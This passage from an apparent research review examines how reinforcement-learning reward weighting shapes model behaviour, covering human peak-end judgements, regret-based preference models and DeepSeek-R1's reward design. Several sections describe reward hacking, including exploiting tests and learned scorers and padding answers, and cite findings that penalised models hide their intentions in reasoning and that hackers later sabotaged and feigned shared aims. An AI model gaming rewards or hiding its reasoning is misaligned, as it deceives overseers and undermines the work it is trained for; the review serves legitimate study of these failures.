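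They also tested some of the winning solutions on new data. In the programming contests, they chose programs using tests they had generated, then submitted them to the organisers' private tests. In the biology task, they trained on data from one tissue and reported results on two other datasets. Unlike timing the same program again, these checks can expose a solution that exploits the tests used in training.

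Hill Sampling never re-measures the current program's score, even though a program that uses random numbers may do worse on another run. This matters less when the score is for a mathematical construction than when it is for a measured time, because a lucky run still produces a construction that anyone can check. But better programs can fail to beat a score that can't be repeated, which slows the search.

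Repeated measurement doesn't help when the scorer makes the same mistake every time. Beck and colleagues observed reward hacking in their own experiments even though the model was frozen, and they added checks on the types and values of the programs' outputs. They also found that, at the precision where circle-packing records now differ, even the order of arithmetic operations could decide whether a packing counted as valid. They rejected two competing records from the web because the circles overlapped slightly when tested with their stricter check. After they shrank the circles to remove the overlap, one of the two still beat their own result.

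Some solutions have weaknesses that the scorer doesn't measure. The organisers of the kernel competition confirmed that TTT-Discover's kernel met the rules, but warned that its use of low-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads. A biologist who reviewed the single-cell result cautioned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insights.

A final check also comes too late to protect training, because the updates have already used the uncorrected scores. Measuring every candidate four times and averaging the results would halve the random error. Repeating only the highest scores in each group before calculating the weights would take fewer measurements, and would target the scores that have the most influence and are the most likely to be inflated.

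## Studies of how people weight the moments of an episode

When a reward comes from human comparisons, someone watches or reads two attempts and chooses the better one. The person gives a single verdict on a whole stretch of behaviour, and the learning algorithm has to work out how much each moment contributed to it. Most algorithms assume that the person adds up the value of all the moments, with equal weights, and tends to prefer the higher total. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the rewards in two clips, this model gives

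P(the person prefers clip 1) = 1/(1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

If two options have equal reward sums, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if one sum is higher by 2, that option has an 88% chance. Training then fits the per-step rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly all recent work on learning from such comparisons used this model.

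The assumption has little effect on ordinary chatbot training, where people compare finished answers and the reward model gives each answer one score, so there are no per-step rewards to add. It matters when people compare clips of a robot or long sessions in which a model takes many turns. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues wrote in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026) that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely used multi-turn comparisons in training.

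The algorithm in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) applies the assumption literally. It first estimates a score for each whole episode from the comparisons, then divides that score equally among the steps, because the labels don't show which steps contributed to it. If an episode of 200 steps has a score of 10, every step gets 0.05, even a step where the robot hit a wall. Averaging over many episodes can correct this, since collisions will occur more often in bad episodes. But if judges consistently give some moments more weight than others, more data will not remove the resulting error.

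### The peak-end rule

The best-known evidence that people don't judge an episode by adding up its moments comes from studies of pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand spent 60 seconds in water at 14 °C. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14 °C and then 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

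Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial. Someone who adds up discomfort should always choose the short one, because the long one contains the same minute and then more pain. During both trials, the students had reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points in the last 30 seconds of the long trial, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the scale, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

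Kahneman and colleagues explain these choices by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. After 60 seconds, average discomfort was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the rest of the long trial. If the 60-second mark was the worst moment, the rule scores the short trial at about 8.4 and the long one at about 7.

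In a related finding, called duration neglect, the length of an episode has little effect on how people judge it. Most of the students remembered which trial was longer. Their comparisons of the two lengths were correct on average, but had a correlation of only 0.16 with their choices. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long trial a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would rather keep a hand in the slowly warming water.

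A person who compares clips of an agent observes what happens but doesn't feel it. Kahneman and colleagues describe two studies in which observers judged in a similar way. In the first, Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given by someone every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. People judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort.

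| Rule | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 |
| Mean | 5 | 4.75 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |

The sum predicts the opposite of what people said. The mean predicts the right direction, but only the peak-end average predicts a large difference. Across all the series in the study, the peak and end together explained 94% of the variation in judgements, and duration explained another 3%.

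The second study, by Redelmeier and Kahneman, followed patients through colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The patients rated their discomfort every minute and evaluated the whole procedure afterwards. Their discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted these evaluations well, and duration had no significant effect. The doctor and nurse also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. Their judgements also depended mainly on the worst and final moments.

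### Where the rule fails

The evidence is weaker for pleasant experiences. An earlier study had found that children who received a chocolate bar and then bubblegum were less satisfied than children who received only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, calculated that this experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They ran three larger experiments with a total of 988 people aged 2 to 97 and found little sign of the rule. In the first, people rated their satisfaction with a gift on a seven-point scale:

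| Gift | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Chocolate bar | 5.72 |
| Lollipop | 4.53 |
| Chocolate bar, then lollipop | 5.76 |
| Lollipop, then chocolate bar | 5.59 |

The peak-end rule predicts a lower rating for the third gift than for the first, but the two ratings were almost the same. Mah and Bernstein calculate that the data favour no effect over a peak-end effect by 12 to 1. The ratings don't fit a sum either, since a second sweet added nothing. They look most like a maximum, though people who gave the chocolate bar the top mark could not rate two sweets higher. People also rated the gifts immediately and without eating them, so they had little to remember, and Mah and Bernstein point out that one would least expect a memory-based shortcut in these conditions.

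*Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) reviews other exceptions. A study of meals found duration neglect and a preference for meals that improved, but no peak-end effect. In a survey about holidays, the peak-end rule was not an especially good predictor. In one experiment, the bias disappeared when nothing distracted the participants. In another, it appeared when people saw a series as numbers but not as a graph. Studies of other primates gave mixed results.

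Lim and colleagues also ran their own test, in which 66 men rated pictures of women one at a time and later rated whole sequences of pictures. The average rating of the pictures in a sequence predicted the sequence's rating better than the peak-end rule did, although the peak and the end each still had some predictive power.

These exceptions suggest that the bias depends on how people give their judgements. It may be stronger in someone who has just read a session of several hundred turns than in someone who can replay two short clips side by side, because the reader has to rely more on memory. This is a guess, since these experiments did not ask people to compare agents.

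### Judging clips of an agent

There is also a good reason to give more weight to the end of a clip taken from the middle of a task. The last moment of the clip affects what the agent can do next, whereas the pain is over once the hand leaves the water. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that speeds towards a wall in a clip that stops just before the crash. The car hasn't received a penalty yet, so the clip's rewards sum to zero. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape, and the small penalty makes the sum negative. The usual model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

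Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. In a task without randomness,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of the clip's rewards + V*(end)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can still get from a given state. The regret model uses the usual model's formula for choice probabilities, but replaces each sum with minus the regret.

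Suppose a van is ten moves from its destination. It loses 1 for each move except the one that reaches the destination, which earns 50. In one clip it drives three moves closer, and in another three moves further away. Both clips sum to −3, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The best possible total from the start is 41. The best possible total from the end of the clip is 44 for the first and 38 for the second. Including the 3 already lost, these become 41 and 35, so the regrets are 0 and 6. The regret model gives the first clip a 99.8% chance of being preferred.

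Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. They taught people the rewards as amounts of money, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task or didn't pay attention, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on how much the van's position had improved or worsened between the start and end of each clip, with a correlation of about 0.3. The regret model also predicted choices better than the summed-reward model. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the person's actual choice of 57% under the regret model, 54% under summed reward and 50% under random guessing,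 so neither model predicted individual choices well.

The researchers then learned rewards from the human choices and calculated the best policy for those rewards. Both models led to near-optimal behaviour with large sets of comparisons, but the regret model did so more often with small sets. This supports the regret model over the sum model, but it doesn't test the peak-end rule, because regret weights each bad decision by how much reward it loses and gives no extra weight to the worst one.

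The usual model has another problem when all clips are equally long. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both clips' sums by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. A learner that assumes people compare sums therefore fits the choices equally well with or without the bonus, even though the bonus can make stalling the best policy, as in the earlier example. In the grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that this learner performed catastrophically badly without a workaround.

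### When people step in to correct a robot

People who supervise a robot also give feedback by correcting it when it goes wrong. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. One aim was to use the timing of a correction to learn how people had valued the robot's behaviour up to that point.

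Wang and Fitzgerald compared two hypotheses. Under steady decline, each moment before the correction is worse than the previous one. Under peak and drop, inspired by the peak-end rule, the value rises to a peak and then falls until the person steps in. For each hypothesis, a neural network learned values that followed the predicted order as closely as possible. The data don't show when a peak occurred, so the peak-and-drop method alternated between estimating its position and updating the values.

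They then used the learned values to infer where the person wanted the robot to go and to predict how soon a correction would come. The goal error in the table measures how far the inferred goal probabilities were from the target probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Goal error | Error in predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

Steady decline did better than peak and drop on both tasks, though the margins of error for the goal task overlap slightly. This may be partly because, for peak and drop, the method also had to estimate where the peak was.

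The comparison provides little evidence about the peak-end rule, which describes how people combine moments into one judgement. Both hypotheses instead describe how value changes over time. Someone who gave every moment equal weight would still see a peak and a drop if the robot started well and then went wrong.

### A peak-end judge and a learner that adds

Suppose a judge scores two clips by the peak-end rule, averaging the values of each clip's best step and last step, while the learner assumes that each score is the sum over all steps. In this invented example, each step of steady work is worth 5, each flashy success 8, and each idle step 0, and the designer wants the highest total.

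| Clip | True total | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, steady, steady | 15 | 5 |
| Idle, idle, flashy | 8 | 8 |

The judge prefers the second clip. To reproduce that choice with a sum of per-step rewards, the learner must give two idle steps and a flashy one a higher total than three steady ones. If each clip is repeated four times to make 12 steps, the learned reward still ranks the second higher, by four times the margin, although the true totals are 60 for the first and 32 for the second.

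How the learner divides credit among the steps can add a further error. If it divides credit equally, as in Bewley and Lecue's method, the idle steps get the same positive reward as the flashy one, and the steady steps get a negative reward. The learner then ranks twelve idle steps above twelve steady ones. The judge would rank them the other way, since the idle clip scores 0 under the peak-end rule and the steady clip scores 5.

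More comparisons can correct the learned reward for idle steps but not for flashy ones. Suppose the judge also compares idle clips with steady ones, and the learner assigns a reward of 0 to idle steps and 5 to steady ones. The learner must then assign more than 15 to a flashy step to match the judge's first choice, though the step's true value is 8. An agent trained on these rewards would give up steady work for a mixture in which one step in three is flashy and the rest are idle. By the true values, such a mixture is better than steady work only if more than five steps in eight are flashy.

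Step order causes a different problem. If the flashy step comes second instead of last, the judge gives the clip a score of 4 and prefers steady work. The clip contains the same steps in either order, so no fixed reward for each kind of step can reproduce both choices. If the two orders are equally common, the best compromise makes the clip worth three steady steps, which still gives the flashy step a reward of 15.

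Researchers have tested only parts of this chain. Observers gave extra weight to the peak and the end when they judged other people's discomfort. Knox and colleagues showed that people's choices between clips of an agent don't follow summed reward, and that a learner that assumes they do can end up with a worse policy. The claim that people give extra weight to an agent's best and last moments is inferred from the pain studies. The claims that this inflates the reward for flashy steps, and that an agent then pursues them, come from arithmetic, not an experiment. The error that Veselý and colleagues found in a neural network arose without any human judge, so it doesn't test these claims.

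### Changing how people judge

A developer can also try to get people to judge as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in the same kind of delivery game. They showed people each clip's sum of rewards or its regret, taught them to calculate one of the two, or only changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to judge by the sum, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to judge by regret.

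The table compares each group with a control group. The last column shows whether rewards learned from the group's choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's choices. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

| Method | Target | People (method / control) | Choices closer to target | Better learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
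| Show the number | Sum | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach, same game | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach, then judge a new game | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach, then judge a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Sum | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

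Showing the numbers worked for both targets, but it requires the true reward, so a developer who is still trying to learn that reward can't do it. Teaching and rewording are practical, but they were tested on small groups.

People who learned to add up rewards in the same game made choices that followed the sum more closely, but the rewards inferred from those choices were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that comparing sums can't reveal everything about the rewards. For example, a constant added to every step's reward cancels out when two clips are equally long. Getting people to choose as the model assumes therefore doesn't help much if the model loses important information.

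Teaching regret did not carry over to the new game, which involved a spaceship and had different rewards. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and those taught regret did report more trouble concentrating than those taught to sum. The control group's choices were also fairly close to what regret would predict, which left less room for improvement. The learned reward improved even though the choices had not moved measurably closer to regret. With ten people per group, that improvement may have come from chance differences between the groups.

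A final experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. One group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a question designed to make people consider both the rewards in the clip and the van's final position. The wording did not significantly move choices towards that target, but it did significantly move them towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck. A developer would therefore have to test how people interpret a new question before choosing a model for their answers.

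## What developers report about full-scale training

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and publicly available model weights. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes much of how it weighted rewards in full-scale training. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then trained R1 in two rounds of reinforcement learning, with supervised training before each.

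| Setting | What DeepSeek used | Reason given in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | None in the formula | None |
| Outcome or process reward | One reward for the finished answer | On reasoning tasks, models hacked learned reward models of both kinds, and retraining those is costly |
| Division by standard deviation | Yes, in groups of 16 answers | Part of GRPO, which is simpler and cheaper than PPO |
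| Averaging | Equal weight for every answer in a group, with token weights not shown | Part of GRPO |
| Length | No length penalty, but a limit of 32,768 tokens, which doubled late in R1-Zero's training | None |
| Combining rewards | Addition, with equal weight for accuracy and format | None |

### Discounting and the setting λ

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which has the same effect as setting γ to 1. DeepSeek's use of GRPO therefore fits Yang and colleagues' statement that nearly all training frameworks use γ = 1, though one developer's model isn't enough to confirm it. The statement is also about training software, whose settings developers can change without saying so.

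Even with γ = 1, a final reward may carry little weight for early tokens. PPO calculates a token's advantage by adding up the critic's errors at that token and all later ones, after multiplying each error by λ, the setting that Veselý and colleagues varied, once per token of distance. The final reward is part of the last error, so with λ = 0.95 its weight is 0.6% for a token 100 tokens earlier and practically zero for one 1,000 tokens earlier. Training on those early tokens relies on the critic's predictions instead. With λ = 1, the errors add up to the actual reward minus the critic's prediction, so the reward has full weight for every token.

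DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on the MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, which *DeepSeek-R1* calls the default in most open-source versions of PPO, and almost as well at λ = 1. *DeepSeek-R1* also explains that a critic struggles with long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward.

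In theory, λ doesn't change which policy is best, but in this test it had a large effect on how well the model learned. A developer who discloses only γ therefore leaves out an important part of the weighting.

### Length limits and hidden length penalties

R1-Zero's answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 of training, and to 65,536 after that. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a clear jump in both accuracy and answer length when the limit rose. An answer cut off at the limit has no final result to check, so it presumably earns no accuracy reward. If so, the limit acts as a length penalty that is zero for answers that finish within it and removes the whole accuracy reward for those that don't.

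Other developers use length limits to shorten answers. ThinkPrune lowers the limit in stages so that the model learns to shorten its reasoning. DAPO instead subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as an answer goes further past a threshold.

During training, R1-Zero's answers became much longer, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek says the answers grew because the model learned to solve problems by thinking for longer. The rise in accuracy makes this plausible, but the weighting may also have lengthened the answers. The usual version of GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, which favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones. It isn't clear from *DeepSeek-R1* whether R1-Zero's training did this, because the main formula treats each answer as a single unit, while the text about clipping refers to individual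 tokens.

The penalty that keeps a policy close to a reference model can affect answer length. In PPO, developers usually subtract this penalty from the reward at every token, so it adds up over the answer. If it averages 0.0001 per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens loses 0.2 and one of 10,000 tokens loses 1, which cancels a reward of 1 for being correct. DeepSeek points out that this may stop answers from getting longer. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead of the rewards. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how much it could change overall.

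That argument is plausible, but the comparison of PPO with GRPO doesn't test it, because the two methods also differ in how they calculate advantages.

### Adding rewards before normalising them

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek summed two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. R1-Zero had often mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added another reward, equal to the fraction of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

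When several rewards are added together, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each one counts from prompt to prompt. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are correct and have the right format, but half use the target language for 99% of their words and the other half for 100%. The rewards differ by only 0.01, but normalisation turns this into advantages of −1 and +1, just as it enlarges small differences in discounted rewards. On a problem where correctness varies, the same difference in language would hardly affect the advantages. The format reward has no effect once every answer earns it.

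DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the model's language use consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, the maths score was about the same and the coding score was slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people prefer reasoning they can read. The test doesn't show whether the drop came from the language reward or from the way normalisation enlarges small differences.

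The language reward is also a mean over words, so padding can raise it. If 100 of 1,000 words are in the wrong language, the score is 0.90, and adding 1,000 words of filler in the right language raises it to 0.95. DeepSeek's test measured language consistency and benchmark scores, neither of which would reveal this padding.

Another way to combine rewards is to make the minor ones depend on correctness. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends this when a model has learned to hack a reward with several components. If accuracy and format are each worth 1 and the rewards are added, a well-formatted wrong answer gets the same total as a correct answer in the wrong format. If format counts only for correct answers, the wrong answer gets nothing. The advice comes from training small models on one or a few GPUs, so it isn't evidence about runs as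 large as R1's.

### Which part of an answer earns the reward

Each of DeepSeek's rewards is a single number for the whole answer, but they don't all depend on the same part of it.

| Reward | What it scores | Where DeepSeek used it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The final result, or a program's behaviour on tests | Reasoning problems |
| Format | The required tags and layout | Reasoning problems and general requests |
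| Language | The reasoning | Both rounds of R1's training |
| Helpfulness | The final summary that the user reads | General requests, late in the second round |
| Harmlessness | The reasoning and the summary | General requests, late in the second round |

DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, so that it would reflect how useful the answer was to the user and interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward covers everything the model writes, because harmful content can appear at any point.

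Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and colleagues that heavily penalising undesirable reasoning teaches a model to hide its intentions behind harmless-looking text. A harmlessness reward that covers the reasoning could have a similar effect if it is strong enough. Scoring only the summary for harmlessness would avoid putting direct pressure on the reasoning, but would leave harmful content there unpenalised.

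DeepSeek weighted whole answers differently in the supervised training between the two rounds, counting correct ones fully and wrong ones not at all. It sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

If a developer keeps every correct answer as a training example, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives those two problems the same weight. Different stages of a model's training can therefore favour different problems, and a list of its reinforcement-learning settings would not show this.

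### DeepSeek's verdict on process rewards

DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It wrote that steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, because automatic labels were not good enough and people can't label steps at the scale required. DeepSeek added that a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the model takes extra computing power and complicates training. It still considered these models useful for choosing among finished answers or guiding a search, and it warned that its failures didn't prove the method could not work.

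DeepSeek gave no figures for the failed attempts and did not say how it had combined the step scores, so we can't tell whether the problem was the scores or the formula for combining them. Cheng and colleagues suspected the formula and tried using the minimum score instead of the sum, but they tested this only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

*DeepSeek-R1* rejects learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of the risk of reward hacking, whether the models score individual steps or only the finished answer. DeepSeek's concern about hacking was therefore more about letting a trained network decide the reward than about rewarding steps.

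The report's remark about critics suggests a further difficulty. If a model often makes a mistake, notices it and fixes it, a low score for the mistaken step is accurate but is weak evidence about the final answer. Taking the minimum of the step scores would penalise the corrected answer as heavily as one where the model never fixed the mistake. Summing the scores would penalise it less but would again reward padding.

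DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is difficult to determine. Yang and colleagues cite a later model, DeepSeekMath-V2, as an example of a model that supplies feedback for its own training. It generates, verifies and refines its work. This suggests that DeepSeek came to accept a model's judgement for some mathematical work. It doesn't show that DeepSeek returned to adding up scores for individual steps, because a judge can also give one verdict on a complete solution.

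### Reward hacking in DeepSeek's own training

R1's final round of training produced reward hacking of the kind DeepSeek had tried to avoid. General requests have no answer key, so DeepSeek used a learned reward model for helpfulness. As training continued, this model's scores rose while R1's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to systematic errors in the reward model, which can give high ratings to answers that people would not prefer.

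DeepSeek had already tried to remove some of these errors. To build the reward model's training data, it had another model compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. It also made sure the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

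The other remedy was to limit how long the reward model could influence training. The second round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the last 400. This weights stages of training rather than the steps of an answer. In the film-trailer experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the exploitable reward only early in training, which gives the model time to unlearn any exploits. DeepSeek's schedule gives the model less time to learn exploits, but leaves no later stage of training to remove them.

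The published evidence doesn't show which order is better, and DeepSeek's report doesn't compare its schedule with the reverse.

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek relied on better checks. It lacked the original tests for 7,655 competition programming problems, so it had a model write programs to generate new ones. It then used correct solutions to discard invalid tests, and from the rest it selected tests that exposed wrong solutions. This makes it harder for a faulty program to pass, however much weight the training algorithm gives to a pass.

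Yang and colleagues cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit rewards later misbehaved more seriously outside the original task, including by committing sabotage and pretending to share their developers' aims. In their survey, Wang and colleagues group hacks by what the model exploits. The simplest use surface features that raise the score, such as length or flattery. Others replace real reasoning with shortcuts, exploit the judge's biases, or interfere with the tests and records used for scoring. DeepSeek reports a hack of a learned scorer but doesn't say whether R1 exploited style, content or something else.

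Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three things: developers compress complicated aims into a simple score, training optimizes strongly for high scores, and the model and its scorer adapt to each other. Combining an episode's rewards into one number is part of that compression, since very different episodes can get the same total. Their explanation therefore allows for weighting as a cause, but it doesn't distinguish the effects of a bad weighting formula from those of bad scores.

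DeepSeek doesn't name the weighting of steps or episodes as a cause of the hacking it saw. In Yang and colleagues' discussion of reward hacking, the clearest evidence against a weighting rule is Cheng and colleagues' work on summed step scores, which is a research experiment, not an account of how a released model was trained. These sources don't show that weighting is unimportant at full scale, because a developer that gives one reward per answer has no step scores to add up and so would not encounter that problem.

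### Runs that developers don't repeat or publish

R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and *DeepSeek-R1* puts its cost at $202,000. Comparing two settings with three random seeds each would take six such runs, which would cost about $1.2 million and take 50 days on the same chips. DeepSeek used much smaller models to compare PPO with GRPO and to test the language reward, so even a report about a very large model may justify its weighting with small experiments.

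Without such comparisons, it is hard to credit a result to one setting. On the hardest problems in MATH, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training. Dividing by the standard deviation may have helped by giving hard problems more weight. But the easier problems reached 90% to 95% early and had little room left to improve, so the hardest ones would probably have shown the largest gain under many other weightings.

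When a new method changes several settings at once, developers also can't easily tell how much each one contributed. Verma notes that the paper introducing DAPO reported beating an R1-Zero result on AIME with half the training steps, while ordinary GRPO scored far lower and collapsed. DAPO differs from ordinary GRPO in its clipping, its choice of groups, its averaging over tokens and its treatment of long answers. The comparison is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show how much the token weights contributed.

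Published reports also rarely include failed runs. Verma describes the public record as the small fraction of runs that worked, and describes a run of his own in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A setting used in several successful models may therefore have failed just as often elsewhere. Developers may also copy settings from one another without testing the alternatives.

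DeepSeek disclosed more about R1 than it had to, including some failures, but R1 dates from January 2025 and the company has since released newer models, including V4. Companies that keep their models closed can withhold the reward formula. If one of them had found that changing the discount factor or using the minimum reward across steps reduced reward hacking at full scale, outsiders would not necessarily know.
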